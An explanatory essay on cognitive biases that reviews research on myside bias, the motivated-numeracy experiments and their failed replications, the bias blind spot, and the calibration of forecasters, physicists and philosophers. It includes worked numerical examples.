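In a 2003 study by the same two researchers, people gave more arguments for their own position than against it, and the size of the imbalance was unrelated to their AOT scores. Macpherson and Stanovich measured myside bias in two ways in 2007, and neither measure was significantly related to AOT or to need for cognition. In 2016, Kahan and Corbin found that liberals and conservatives with high AOT scores disagreed more about climate change than those with low scores. A later study by Stenhouse and colleagues didn't reproduce that result, but it also didn't find that open-minded people disagreed less.

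Hubeny, Nahon and colleagues (2025), in *Who Falls for Misinformation and Why?*, gave the paradox a better test, because they measured bias separately from the ability to tell true from false. In their first study, 274 American Democrats and Republicans judged whether each of 80 political headlines was true. Half of the headlines were true, and half of each kind favoured each party. The researchers then used signal detection theory, a method for separating how well people can distinguish two things from how readily they say yes. It gives two scores:

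d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

H is the share of true headlines a person accepts, and F is the share of false ones. The function z converts a share into a position on a bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. A high d′ means the person is good at telling true headlines from false ones. A high c means they are reluctant to accept any headline. Myside bias is a person's c for headlines that favour the other party minus their c for headlines that favour their own.

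Suppose someone accepts 70% of true headlines and 40% of false ones when they favour her party, but only 40% of true headlines and 15% of false ones when they favour the other party. Her d′ is about 0.78 in both cases, so she is equally good at telling true headlines from false ones. But her c is −0.14 for her own side and 0.64 for the other, and the difference of 0.78 is her myside bias. The average in the study was 0.66.

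People who scored higher on cognitive reflection and actively open-minded thinking (AOT) were better at telling true from false, with correlations of .30 and .28. The correlations were similar (.32 and .37) in a second study, in which 222 people judged statements about COVID-19 vaccines. Myside bias correlated only weakly with cognitive reflection (.11 in the first study and −.12 in the second) and with AOT (.13 and −.12). Only the .13 was statistically significant. It meant that people with higher AOT scores showed slightly more bias, and it disappeared once the researchers adjusted for party. None of the 15 traits they measured, from self-esteem to intellectual humility, was reliably linked to myside bias in both studies.

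Measurement noise can't explain why the correlation is so weak, though it could explain some of the weak correlations between intelligence and single reasoning tasks. The bias score had a reliability of .75 in the first study, and correcting for unreliability in both measures would only raise the correlation from .11 to about .14. Samples of this size could still miss a weak link, but the correlations in the two studies ran in opposite directions.

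Stanovich and Toplak explain the paradox by arguing that myside bias involves convictions, while most other biases involve ordinary beliefs. If you learned that all roses on some distant planet were brown, you would accept it, but if you learned that everyone there considered left-handed people morally inferior, you would want to argue. Open-mindedness may be enough to loosen ordinary beliefs but not convictions. Baron similarly argues that people sincerely endorse open-minded standards and mostly follow them, but sometimes fail to where they are strongly committed.

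The wording of the questionnaires may also contribute. Someone who agrees that "beliefs should always be revised in response to new information" can have any belief in mind. Stanovich and Toplak point out that a secular person may be thinking of a preference for Pepsi over Coke, while a religious person thinks of God. They offer this to explain religious people's low AOT scores, but it would also make the scale a poor guide to how people treat the beliefs they care about most.

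They also suggest, more radically, that it may be a mistake to look for biased people at all, and better to look for beliefs that resist contrary evidence. People who show a lot of myside bias on one subject don't tend to show a lot on another, but some beliefs reliably provoke more of it than others.

A German study partly supports this. In *Ideologically biased evaluation of evidence*, Stolp, Finn and colleagues (2026) asked 1,359 people to judge 20 factual statements about climate and energy or about crime and migration. Each person's bias score was how much better they did when the correct answer suited the political right than when it suited the left. The direction of people's bias on one subject correlated at .35 with its direction on the other, as expected, since people who are right-wing about migration are often right-wing about energy. The size of the bias, regardless of direction,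 correlated at only .10. The scores are rough, and someone who has only read one side's facts would look biased without having reasoned badly. Still, there is little sign of a general trait of one-sidedness that one could screen people for.

### The skin cream and the gun ban

The claim that ability makes bias worse is well known mainly because of an experiment by the Yale law professor Dan Kahan. In *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government*, Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2017) gave 1,111 American adults a test of numeracy (skill in understanding and using numbers) and then a table to interpret. Some people read that the table showed trial results for a new skin-rash cream.

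| | Rash got better | Rash got worse |
|---|---|---|
| Used the cream | 223 | 75 |
| Did not use the cream | 107 | 21 |

They had to decide whether people who used the cream were more likely to get better or more likely to get worse than those who didn't. The two groups were different sizes, so the right comparison is between proportions. People who used the cream did worse, with 74.8% getting better (223 out of 298), compared with 83.6% of those who didn't use it (107 out of 128). It is easy to conclude wrongly that the cream works by looking only at the top row, where 223 people got better and 75 got worse, or only at the first column, where 223 people got better with the cream and 107 without it.

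For other participants, the same figures showed whether crime had gone up or down in cities with and without a ban on carrying concealed handguns in public. The researchers also swapped the column headings for half the participants on each topic, so the correct answer was sometimes that the cream or the ban worked and sometimes that it didn't.

Only 41% of people got the task right, fewer than if they had guessed by coin toss, because the shortcuts lead to the wrong answer. When the data were about a skin cream, numerate people did better and politics made no difference. When they were about a gun ban, liberals did better if the correct answer was that the ban reduced crime, and conservatives did better if it was that the ban increased crime. Surprisingly, this political gap was widest among the most numerate people. When the correct answer went against their politics, they did no better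 than people who were bad with numbers.

Kahan and colleagues think that numerate people use their skill selectively. Suppose a numerate liberal glances at the table and the ban seems to have increased crime. She doesn't like that answer, so she works out the proportions and finds that it is wrong. If her first glance wrongly suggests that the ban reduced crime, she accepts the answer without checking it. A less numerate liberal can't correct the unwelcome answer even if he wants to, so his politics affect his answers less.

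The motive, in their account, is to stay in good standing with one's own group. An ordinary citizen's opinion about gun control or climate change has no noticeable effect on crime or the climate, so being wrong costs that person nothing. Disagreeing with friends and colleagues can cost them trust, or even work. A false belief can therefore serve a person's goals quite well, which makes it a failure of epistemic rationality but not necessarily of instrumental rationality. Kahan and colleagues stress that this happens only when a factual question has become a badge of group membership, and that few questions have. Americans don't divide into camps over whether antibiotics work. (Whether the dangers of AI are turning into such a badge is a question for later.)

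The theory is ingenious, but it rests on a fairly small experiment. Only about 280 people saw each of the four versions of the table, and the average numeracy score was 3.7 out of nine. The crucial comparison was between highly numerate liberals and conservatives who saw a particular version of the gun table, and there can't have been many of them.

### What happened when others tried it

The replications are confusing, partly because researchers use the term "motivated numeracy" for two different findings. In *Motivated numeracy and active reasoning in a Western European sample*, Connor, Sullivan and colleagues (2020) ran a version of the experiment about immigration policy with 746 people, most of them British. People did better when the right answer suited their politics, but this gap was no wider among more numerate people. Connor and colleagues reported reproducing the motivated numeracy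 effect, by which they meant the gap. Other researchers count the study as a failure to replicate, because the original experiment was remarkable for finding that the gap widened with numeracy.

Connor and colleagues also listed four earlier successes. Kahan and Ellen Peters repeated their own experiment with 1,596 people. Washburn and Skitka tested 1,347 people on several issues, including health care and nuclear power. Khanna and Sood ran three studies about firearms, and Nurse and Grant tested 504 Australians on climate change. Michael Stagnaro, Ben Tappin and David Rand later counted only one success by an independent team (the Australian one), six failures and three mixed results.

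Kahan and Peters replied that the effect shows up only in large samples that represent ordinary Americans, and that the failed replications had used small groups of people who were easy to recruit. Their objection had some merit, since one of the failed replications had only 55 participants. Connor and colleagues had planned for 1,600 people but could afford fewer than half that number, so they could have missed a modest effect.

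Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023) tried to meet this objection in *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning*. They tested 2,355 people from AmeriSpeak, a panel whose members are chosen at random from the American population. Before publishing, they had one of the original authors confirm that the panel was representative enough. Each participant saw a table about one of five issues: gun control, health care, illegal immigration, police accountability or higher taxes. The tables used the same figures as Kahan's.

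People were 9.3 percentage points more likely to answer correctly when the right answer suited their politics, so they did favour their own side. More numerate people were also more accurate, but numeracy helped about equally with unwelcome answers (estimated effect 0.110) and welcome ones (0.111). The interaction between numeracy and whether the answer was welcome was 0.002 (P = .94), when it should have been clearly positive under Kahan's theory. There was no sign of it among either liberal Democrats or conservative Republicans.

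On gun control, the original topic, the result leaned the opposite way from Kahan's. When the correct answer suited their politics, people in the lower half for numeracy did 19 points better, while those in the upper half did only 2 points better, although the interaction was not statistically significant (P = .089). Only taxation showed a pattern resembling Kahan's, and that wasn't significant either (P = .069). With five issues, a couple of nearly significant results in opposite directions are about what one would expect from chance.

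This study should carry more weight than the others because it had twice as many participants as the original, it used the kind of sample Kahan and Peters had asked for, and the researchers had registered their plan in advance.

Later results are mostly similar. *Overcoming ideology-consistent biases* (Gustafsson, Lindholm and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments with about 1,000 people each in the United Kingdom. The political table was about whether more generous rules for Muslim prayer rooms in German towns had increased or reduced support for Islamic extremism. In the second experiment, people with strongly authoritarian and traditionalist views answered correctly 64% of the time when extremism had gone up but only 31% of the time when it had gone down. Such gaps were no wider among more numerate people. This is weaker evidence than Stagnaro's because the main analyses included only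 the roughly 320 people in each experiment with the strongest views in either direction.

Gustafsson and colleagues did find that a political topic lowered the accuracy of highly numerate people more than that of people with poor number skills. In the first experiment, highly numerate people were right 88.5% of the time about the skin cream and 68.3% of the time about the prayer rooms. In the second, their accuracy fell from 85.4% to 75.4%. People with poor number skills did about equally badly on both topics. The researchers suspect that people who could do the sum don't bother when a political topic gives them a ready-made answer. If so, ability helps less on political questions, but the highly numerate still did far better than everyone else.

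Explaining how to calculate the proportions barely reduced the bias, perhaps because people didn't read the explanation. When the researchers printed the percentages in the table, the 31% rose to 62% and the 64% didn't change. No comparison group saw the same table twice without help, so practice may account for part of the improvement. But the result suggests that people distort the evidence much less when the right answer is obvious.

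Stolp and colleagues come closest to providing recent support for the second claim. In their larger sample, people who knew more about current politics had slightly stronger biases (a correlation of .15). But education was unrelated to the strength of bias (.01), and political knowledge isn't the same as cognitive ability. Political knowledge may also result from partisanship, since people who care about politics tend to follow the news.

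### Can biased-looking judgements be rational?

So far, "bias" has meant that people judge evidence differently depending on whether it suits them. People can do this without wanting to reach a particular conclusion. Suppose a supporter of a handgun ban thinks there is an 80% chance that it would reduce crime, and a sceptic thinks the chance is 20%. Before seeing the result of a new study, both think the study is equally likely to be sound or worthless. A sound study gets the direction of the effect right 90% of the time, and a worthless one gets it right 50% of the time. The study reports that the ban reduces crime.

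For the supporter, a sound study had a .8 × .9 + .2 × .1 = .74 chance of reporting this result, compared with .5 for a worthless one. The chance that the study is sound therefore rises from 50% to .74 ÷ (.74 + .5), or about 60%. For the sceptic, a sound study had only a .2 × .9 + .8 × .1 = .26 chance of reporting it, so the chance that the study is sound falls from 50% to .26 ÷ (.26 + .5), or about 34%. Both have followed the rules of probability exactly, yet they reach opposite views of the same study's quality. Both have also moved towards the study's conclusion, the supporter from 80% to 90% and the sceptic from 20% to 37%.

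Tappin, Gordon Pennycook and Rand applied this idea to Kahan's theory in 2021. Liberals and conservatives differ in their factual beliefs as well as their loyalties, so an experiment that records only people's politics can't separate the effects of the two. People who reason well may give more weight to what they already believe about the facts, which would widen the political split among them even if none of them cared about agreeing with their party. The same explanation could apply to surveys that find able or open-minded people further apart on climate change. Polarisation among able people is therefore not, on its own, evidence of motivated reasoning, which is reasoning steered by the conclusion one wants to reach.

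Gustafsson and colleagues object that the table task has a correct answer whatever one believes about the world, because the task is to work out what the figures show. This is right about anyone who can do the calculation. But someone who can't has to guess what a real study found, and it is quite sensible to guess that it found what they already think is true. Gustafsson and colleagues also argue that people form their prior beliefs through motivated reasoning in the first place, for instance by choosing news they find agreeable. That is plausible, but their experiments didn't test it.

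Stagnaro and colleagues tried to separate the two influences by asking people beforehand what they believed about the issue. People were 6 points more likely to be right when the answer matched their prior beliefs, and still 8 points more likely when it suited their politics. So prior beliefs seem to matter, but they don't account for the whole political gap. Some of those 8 points might come from prior beliefs that the questions didn't measure. Numeracy didn't significantly change either effect, so there was no extra polarisation among more numerate people to explain.

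Stanovich has become less sure that myside bias is always irrational, and he and Toplak now say that earlier researchers oversimplified by just adding it to the list of thinking errors. But even when it is rational to rely on prior beliefs, the conclusions are only as good as those beliefs. If a group of very able people all start from the same mistaken assumption, they will each be inclined to doubt the evidence against it, and picking even abler people who share the assumption won't fix that. Their ability still helps, because it makes them more accurate about both welcome and unwelcome evidence, but it doesn't show which way they were leaning before they looked.

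## Are able people worse at seeing their own biases?

People could correct for a bias if they noticed it, but most find biases easier to see in others than in themselves, a tendency psychologists call the bias blind spot. In several studies, able people had a slightly larger blind spot than everyone else. The studies don't support the claim, made in a popular retelling, that clever people are more biased. They also don't establish that the larger blind spot is a mistake, because someone who is less biased than average is right to say so.

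### Scoring a blind spot

Researchers describe a bias, usually without calling it one, and ask people how much they show it and how much the average person does. The blind spot score is the rating for the average person minus the rating for oneself, averaged over several biases.

Suppose a woman rates the average person and herself on three biases, from 1 (not at all) to 7 (very much). For the halo effect, which includes thinking better of people because they are good-looking, she gives the average person 6 and herself 4. For the bandwagon effect, which is believing something because many others do, she gives 5 and 2. For the ostrich effect, which is avoiding bad news, she gives 4 and 4. The differences are 2, 3 and 0, so her score is their average, 5 ÷ 3 = 1.67. A score of zero would mean she considers herself typical, and a negative score would mean she considers herself more biased than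 other people.

The idea comes from *The Bias Blind Spot* (Pronin, Lin and Ross, 2002). In their first survey, 24 Stanford students rated themselves and the average American on eight biases, using a nine-point scale. They gave themselves 5.31 on average and the average American 6.75. Students at a prestigious university might be right to think they reason better than the average American, so the researchers asked 30 other students to compare themselves with their classmates. The gap shrank from 1.44 points to 0.80 and was statistically significant for only four of the eight biases. In a third survey, 76 travellers at San Francisco airport also thought they were less biased than the other people flying that day.

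The students did, however, rate themselves as slightly more prone than their classmates to procrastination, fear of public speaking and underestimating how long a task will take (5.68 against 5.05), although this difference could be due to chance. Pronin and colleagues point out that people find out about these failings. People know when they have missed a deadline, but they may never learn that a colleague's good looks led them to overrate him.

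Pronin and Matthew Kugler later proposed that people judge others by their behaviour but judge themselves by looking inward. Because biases mostly work unconsciously, people find none when they look inward and conclude that they are unbiased. *Hypothesized drivers of the bias blind spot* (Mandel, Collins and colleagues, 2022) found only weak support for this. Even when judging themselves, participants said they had thought more about how people generally behave than about what was going on in anyone's head. How much people favoured introspection when judging themselves had a correlation of only .11 with their blind spot.

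### A small correlation and a large headline

Most early studies of the blind spot used social biases such as the halo effect. In *Cognitive sophistication does not attenuate the bias blind spot*, West, Meserve and Stanovich (2012) studied classic reasoning errors instead, such as base-rate neglect, anchoring and outcome bias. University students rated how prone they and the average student at their university were to each error. They also reported their SAT scores, took the cognitive reflection test, and completed questionnaires on need for cognition and actively open-minded thinking (AOT). Finally, they worked through problems that tested whether they actually made the errors.

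In the first of two studies, with 482 students, the size of the blind spot correlated positively with all four measures of ability and thinking style. The correlations ranged from about .10 to .26, so even the largest accounted for only 7% of the variance. The correlation with cognitive reflection was about .10 in both studies, but it wasn't statistically significant in the second, which had fewer students.

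West and colleagues found little sign that the able students were right about themselves. Ability had little to do with how well students did on most of the problems, and those with smaller blind spots made just as many of the errors. The researchers suggested that able people are used to doing better than others on mental tasks and expected to do better on these too. That was a sensible guess, but the biases in the study were mostly ones that earlier research had found to be unrelated to ability.

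The more able students had a slight advantage on three of the nine problems, which tested outcome bias, myside bias and anchoring. Yet for outcome bias and myside bias, students with higher SAT scores didn't have significantly larger blind spots. They seem to have expected to do well in general, with little idea of which problems they would do well on.

A 2012 article in *The New Yorker* said that "intelligence seems to make things worse". This is defensible if "things" means the blind spot, but many readers concluded that clever people are more biased in general. A blind spot is a belief about one's own biases, and someone can be wrong about how biased they are without being any more biased. West and colleagues wrote that most biases studied either become less common as ability rises or don't vary with it. Their paper's title claims only that ability doesn't shrink the blind spot.

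### The link disappears, then returns

Scopelliti, Morewedge and colleagues (2015), in *Bias Blind Spot*, built a questionnaire about 14 biases, most of them social, and gave it to 661 Americans who do paid tasks online. On average, people rated the average American 1.48 points more susceptible to these biases than themselves on a seven-point scale, and about 85% had a clear blind spot. The blind spot also seems to be a fairly stable trait, since scores in an earlier sample correlated at .80 with the same people's scores eight days later.

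But people with higher ability didn't consistently have larger blind spots. Among the 248 who reported SAT scores, the blind spot correlated at .10 with the verbal score, which wasn't significant, and at −.13 with the math score. Another 101 people took a twelve-question reflection test, and those who did better had smaller blind spots (a correlation of −.23), the opposite of what West and colleagues had found. With so few people, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from −.41 to −.04. The blind spot was also unrelated to all six parts of the decision-making battery by Bruine de Bruin, Parker and Fischhoff, though only 100 people took it.

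People may misremember or inflate their SAT scores, and more than half of the people Scopelliti and colleagues asked didn't report one. Mandel and colleagues avoided these problems by giving people an ability test, with items such as number series and incomplete patterns. In their first experiment, 653 Canadian and American adults each rated seven of Scopelliti's 14 biases. In the second, 404 adults rated six biases, four of which were errors of reasoning. This time people rated themselves and others at separate points in the session, with other tasks in between.

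The blind spot correlated with ability at .20 in both experiments, and with actively open-minded thinking at .16 and .19. The first experiment used the same biases as Scopelliti and colleagues, so the choice of biases can't explain why they didn't find the link. These studies are better because they used a tested measure of ability and larger samples, so there is probably a positive link, though a very small one. Ability and the blind spot share 4% of their variance, and if you pick two people at random, the more able one will have the larger blind spot about 56% of the time.

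### Two different ways to get .20

The blind spot score is a person's rating of other people's bias minus their rating of their own, so able people can have a higher score because they rate themselves as less biased or because they rate others as more biased. Mandel and colleagues looked at the two ratings separately, which earlier studies had not done.

| Correlation with ability | First experiment | Second experiment |
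|---|---|---|
| Blind spot | .20 | .20 |
| Rating of oneself | −.17 | .01 |
| Rating of others | −.02 | .20 |

The correlation between ability (A) and the difference between the ratings of others (O) and oneself (S) is

r(A, O − S) = [r(A, O) × s(O) − r(A, S) × s(S)] ÷ s(O − S)

where each s is a standard deviation. In the first experiment this gives (−.02 × 0.97 + .17 × 1.27) ÷ 0.98 = .20, nearly all of it from the ratings people gave themselves. In the second it gives (.20 × 1.13 − .01 × 1.28) ÷ 1.08 = .20, nearly all of it from the ratings they gave others.

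In the first experiment, able people rated themselves as less biased than less able people rated themselves, but both groups rated others the same. In the second, the two groups gave themselves the same ratings, but able people rated others as more biased. If intelligence made people blind to their own biases, able people should have rated themselves as less biased in both experiments. Participants in the second had just attempted problems designed to bring out the biases, which perhaps made the able ones more modest, but the researchers didn't test that.

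The identical correlations therefore make the finding look replicated, but its details didn't replicate. This may also be why earlier studies disagreed.

### When is a blind spot a mistake?

Burgoyne and colleagues estimate that about nine in ten people with an IQ of 130 are more rational than average. These more rational people would be right to say they are less biased than the average person, but saying so would still give them a positive blind spot score.

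If everyone knew exactly how biased they were and agreed on how biased the average person is, ability would correlate with the blind spot exactly as strongly as it correlates with avoiding the biases in the questionnaire, which is roughly .20 to .35 for single reasoning tasks. So if ability does help people avoid these biases, a correlation of .20 between ability and the blind spot is about what one would expect from people who know themselves fairly well.

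Mandel and colleagues' second experiment tested whether more able people are less biased. To measure anchoring, the researchers asked half the participants whether the tallest redwood is more than 85 feet tall and the other half whether it is more than 1,000 feet tall. Everyone then estimated its height. The two groups' average estimates were 190 and 845 feet, but the gap was smaller among more able people. They were also less prone to outcome bias, which the researchers measured by asking whether a doctor had been right to order a risky operation, and to belief bias, which is judging an argument by whether its conclusion sounds true. Ability made no detectable difference to the conjunction fallacy, the halo effect or the self-serving bias (taking credit for success and blaming failure on circumstances).

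Able people were less biased in three of the six tests, but Mandel and colleagues rejected this as the explanation for their larger blind spots. If it were the explanation, taking account of each person's actual bias should have weakened the link between ability and blind spot size. For those three biases, doing so made no significant difference.

They rejected this explanation too firmly. Each participant saw only one version of each problem, which is enough to show that a group is biased but reveals very little about any one member. Somebody who reads "85 feet" and guesses 200 may have been swayed by the anchor, or may know little about redwoods. Adjusting for such a noisy measure would remove little of the link even if the explanation were entirely right. The researchers did find that people with a larger blind spot for the halo effect showed less of a halo effect, but they tested six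 biases, so one such result may be luck.

There is better evidence that people in general misjudge how they compare with others. Mandel and colleagues asked participants to compare themselves with the average respondent to the same survey. If everyone had judged accurately, the average rating would have been the same for oneself and for others. In the first experiment, the averages were 4.20 for oneself and 4.73 for others, so some people must have been too kind to themselves or too harsh on others, but we can't tell who from the averages.

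The gap of 0.53 is also much smaller than the 1.48 that Scopelliti and colleagues found, using the same biases and scale, when participants compared themselves with the average American. The comparison is rough because the two studies recruited people differently, but the Stanford gap also shrank when the students compared themselves with classmates. A good part of the usual blind spot may come from a low opinion of the general public.

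### Are people just repeating what they read?

Mandel and colleagues prefer another explanation, that the questionnaire itself produces much of the effect. A typical item in their second experiment began "Psychologists have found that people tend to", followed by a description of the bias. Participants then said how far the average respondent shows this tendency. The description gave them good reason to say that the average respondent shows it, but much less reason to think they showed it themselves, since a general tendency need not hold for any one person.

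If so, most people should rate others above the midpoint of the scale, and their ratings of themselves should vary more. Both predictions came true. In the first experiment, 74.4% of people gave others an average rating above the midpoint, while 49.6% did so for themselves. In the second, the figures were 77.7% and 61.9%. Self-ratings varied more for every bias.

This isn't a very demanding test. If people think others are more biased than themselves, for whatever reason, more of them will rate others above the midpoint, so the 74.4% and 49.6% are largely another measure of the blind spot. A better experiment, which Mandel and colleagues didn't run, would change the description, for example by telling some participants that the tendency is rare, and see whether the gap closes.

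Results from 2002 give some support to both sides. The Stanford students thought that their parents, like themselves, were less biased than the average American. For seven of the eight biases, they thought their parents were about as biased as they were. That fits the explanation, because people can't infer much about a particular parent from a description of people in general, though students may also just think well of their parents. On the other hand, the students also rated procrastination and fear of public speaking in the same questionnaire, and they didn't rate others as worse on those.

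The last experiment by Pronin and colleagues is harder to explain by the wording, because participants judged a particular peer rather than people in general. Each participant took what they believed was a test of social intelligence alongside a peer, and either both did well or both did badly. Participants who did well tended to rate the test as more valid than those who did badly. They thought their peer's opinion of the test was biased by the peer's result, but that their own similar opinion was unbiased. The wording probably enlarges the blind spot in questionnaires, but it is unlikely to account for all of it.

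### Advice and training

Whatever causes the blind spot, it matters more if it affects what people do. Scopelliti and colleagues asked 178 people to guess the weights of 30 household objects from photographs and dimensions. After each guess they saw what they believed was another participant's guess and could revise their own. The researchers measured how much weight people gave to the advice:

weight on advice = (final guess − first guess) ÷ (advice − first guess)

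Someone who first guesses 10 pounds, sees someone else's guess of 20 and changes to 12 gives the advice a weight of 2 ÷ 10 = 0.2. Everyone stuck mostly to their own opinion, but people with large blind spots (one standard deviation above average) gave advice slightly less weight than people with small ones (one standard deviation below), 0.16 compared with 0.22. The experiment didn't measure ability, so it can't show whether able people ignore advice more.

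In another experiment, 297 people answered nine questions that test for the fundamental attribution error, the tendency to attribute people's behavior to their character when the situation would explain it. Some had first read a short text describing the error and how to avoid it, and the rest had read about something else. The training helped people with blind spot scores below 2.55 but had no significant effect on people with higher scores. Scopelliti and colleagues concluded that a large blind spot makes people resist correction.

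The study's own regression suggests that people with large blind spots may have gained less from the training because they made fewer errors to begin with. Each extra point on the blind spot scale went with about 14% fewer errors among people who hadn't had the training, but made no difference among those who had. This error is one of the 14 biases in the questionnaire, so at least some of the people who claimed to be less biased than average seem to have been right.

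### Forensic examiners

Forensic experts, whose opinions can help to convict someone, don't seem to recognise their own biases well, even though they are trained and see how their colleagues go wrong. Mandel and colleagues cite a 2017 global survey of forensic examiners by Jeff Kukucka and others, and a 2018 study of forensic evaluators by Zappala and others. In both, experts considered bias a problem among other forensic experts but saw much less of it in their own judgements.

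A single examiner may well be less biased than her colleagues, but examiners as a group can't be less biased than the average examiner. Their high ability doesn't justify thinking otherwise, because they are comparing themselves with people who had the same kind of training and do the same work. The same applies to a team of gifted AI researchers who each worry that enthusiasm or fear has distorted their colleagues' view of the technology's dangers, but not their own. Some of them may be right, but neither their confidence nor their test scores help much in identifying which ones, so it makes sense to have somebody outside the team check the judgement.

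## What do accurate forecasters have besides intelligence?

Experts misjudge their own biases, and researchers have found that psychologists, physicists and philosophers also make systematic mistakes on questions from their own fields. Low ability or poor education can't easily explain those mistakes. Forecasting tournaments let researchers measure what separates people who judge uncertain questions well from people who don't. Intelligence helps, but several other things help as much or more.

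### Psychologists and small samples

In 1971, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published the results of a questionnaire they had handed out at two professional meetings of psychologists. The questionnaire described an experiment on 20 people with a statistically significant result (the effect was 2.23 standard errors from zero). It asked how likely the result was to be significant again if the researcher tested ten more people and analyzed them separately.

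The median answer was about 85%, but a reasonable answer is 48%. Even if the first experiment measured the effect exactly right, a group half the size should give a result about 2.23 × √½ = 1.58 standard errors from zero, and the test in the question requires 1.64. The second experiment is therefore slightly more likely to fail than to succeed. Only nine of the 84 respondents answered between 40% and 60%. Tversky and Kahneman concluded that researchers expect a small sample to resemble the whole population much more closely than it does.

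We can't infer from 84 volunteers how common this mistake is among scientists. The article also gives few details about how the study was run. Peer Community In, a service that reviews research plans, called the article "shockingly sparse" on method when recommending a replication by Hong and Feldman in 2023.

### Physicists and error bars

Physicists publish a measurement with an error bar, which shows how far off they think it might be. In *Assessing Uncertainty in Physical Constants* (2002, first published in 1986), Henrion and Fischhoff counted how often later, more precise measurements were more than 2.3 standard deviations from the old ones. If the error bars were right, this would happen about 2% of the time. In *The Expected Value of Information and the Probability of Surprise* (1999), Hammitt and Shlyakhter put the actual figure at about 10% to 40%.

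Robert Millikan's 1912 measurement of the electron's charge was off by three standard deviations because he used a wrong value for the viscosity of air. Measurements of the speed of light between 1875 and 1958 shifted by far more than their error bars allowed. According to the blog post *Scientific progress goes zig-zag* (2016), a dip in the measured values in the 1930s and 1940s even led some physicists to propose that the speed of light was changing.

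Bailey (2016), in *Not Normal*, repeated the exercise on a much larger scale, with 41,000 measurements of 3,200 quantities. He took pairs of measurements of the same quantity and divided the difference between them by their combined uncertainty:

z = |x₁ − x₂| ÷ √(u₁² + u₂²)

If one laboratory reports 100 ± 3 and another 125 ± 4, then z = 25 ÷ 5 = 5. If the error bars are accurate and the errors follow a bell curve, about six pairs in ten million should disagree by more than that. Bailey found such disagreements in 2% of pairs in medicine, 2.4% in particle physics and 3.3% in nuclear physics.

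The figure was highest, at 12%, for studies in which several laboratories measured the same thing without knowing the expected answer or one another's results. Unsuspected problems are a better explanation for this than motivated reasoning, since nobody in these studies could have aimed for a number they hoped to get. At the LEP particle collider near Geneva, it took years for anyone to discover that stray current from local electric trains was disturbing the magnets.

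It's hard to blame physicists for not thinking of the trains, but they can make their error bars longer if they know that those in their field have usually been too short. The record suggests they haven't done this enough. Physicists still do fairly well compared with other people. Hammitt and Shlyakhter report that when experts or lay people give a range they are 98% sure contains some quantity, the true value typically falls outside it 20% to 45% of the time.

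### Philosophers and the order of questions

Philosophers are a good test of whether training in reasoning protects people from bias, because reasoning is most of their job. *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* (Schwitzgebel and Cushman, 2015) compared 497 people who had graduate degrees in philosophy to 921 academics who had graduate degrees in other subjects.

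Every participant judged two versions of the trolley problem. In one, you can save five people from a runaway boxcar by switching it to a track where it will kill one person. In the other, you can save them by pushing a hiker into its path. Philosophers disagree about whether the two actions are equally bad, but the order in which someone reads about them shouldn't affect their judgment. In this study it had a large effect. Across all participants, 24% of those who read about the switch first rated the two actions the same, compared with 45% of those who read about the push first. When a trapdoor replaced the push, the figures were 46% and 70%.

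The order of the cases affected philosophers about as much as other academics. Professors who specialised in ethics rated the two cases equally 26% of the time in one order and 56% in the other. The gap was smaller among the other philosophers (42% and 52%), although this difference between the groups could be due to chance.

Participants also chose between two responses to a disaster, such as a disease expected to kill 800 people. One response would save 200 for certain, and the other had a one in four chance of saving everyone. Among the philosophers, 79% chose the gamble when the outcomes were described as deaths, but only 32% did when they were described as lives saved. Among the other academics, the figures were 83% and 43%.

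Schwitzgebel and Cushman tried to eliminate these effects by asking half the participants to consider other ways of describing each case and making them wait 15 seconds before answering. These participants took about twice as long, but order and wording swayed them just as much. Philosophers who said they were experts on these problems did no better.

David Mandel has argued that such answers might be rational, because "200 people will be saved" could mean that at least 200 will be. Schwitzgebel and Cushman reply that the wording should then have the same effect wherever it appears. But people's answers moved towards an even split when they had already seen a similar problem with the opposite wording. A more serious limitation is that these were quick answers to a survey. A philosopher who spends a year on an article about the trolley problem may be much harder to sway. Schwitzgebel and Cushman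 say they are still inclined to believe this, though they haven't found evidence for it.

### Why "Nobel disease" proves little

"Nobel disease" is a joking name for the tendency of some Nobel prizewinners to take up strange ideas later in life. The chemist Linus Pauling promoted large doses of vitamin C as a treatment for cancer, and Kary Mullis, who won the chemistry prize for a method of copying DNA, denied that HIV causes AIDS. These cases show that someone can do brilliant science and still hold badly supported beliefs.

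Examples of "Nobel disease" can't show how often laureates adopt odd beliefs. More than 600 people have won a Nobel Prize in the sciences, and the people who compile these examples look for odd beliefs, not for laureates who never had any. To estimate a rate, someone would have to check every laureate, or a random sample, by a standard fixed in advance. We'd also need to compare them with scientists of similar age and achievement who didn't win, though newspapers have less reason to print those scientists' eccentric opinions. The word "disease" also suggests that winning the prize causes the beliefs, which nobody could establish without knowing what the laureates believed beforehand.

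### Experts who know how much they know

Some experts judge their own uncertainty well. Weather forecasters, the classic example, are well calibrated. When they say there is a 70% chance of rain, it rains about 70% of the time. Hammitt and Shlyakhter attribute this to practice on many similar events with quick feedback. They also cite a study in which doctors estimated their patients' chances of survival reasonably well, whereas financial analysts have overestimated how fast company earnings would grow.

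Weather forecasters also state their confidence as a number. Fischhoff points out in *Issues in Science and Technology* that we can't tell experts who know how much they know from overconfident ones unless they state their confidence explicitly and we check those statements against experience.

The usual way to do the checking is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier introduced in 1950. It adds up the squared differences between the forecast and what happened, counting an outcome as 1 if it occurred and 0 if it didn't. For someone who says there is a 75% chance of rain:

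it rains: (1 − .75)² + (0 − .25)² = 0.125

it stays dry: (0 − .75)² + (1 − .25)² = 1.125

A score of 0 is perfect and 2 is the worst possible. Someone who always says 50% gets 0.5 every time. Forecasters can expect their best score when they report what they believe. A forecaster who believes the chance is 75% should expect an average score of 0.75 × 0.125 + 0.25 × 1.125 = 0.375 if she says 75%, but 0.25 × 2 = 0.5 if she exaggerates and says 100%.

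### Forecasting world politics

Political experts are rarely scored this way. In a study that began in the 1980s and was published in 2005, the psychologist Philip Tetlock asked experts to give probabilities for events up to five years ahead, such as a peaceful end to apartheid in South Africa or a coup against Mikhail Gorbachev. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Mellers, Stone and colleagues, 2015) reports that the experts often struggled to beat simple statistical models, or even chance.

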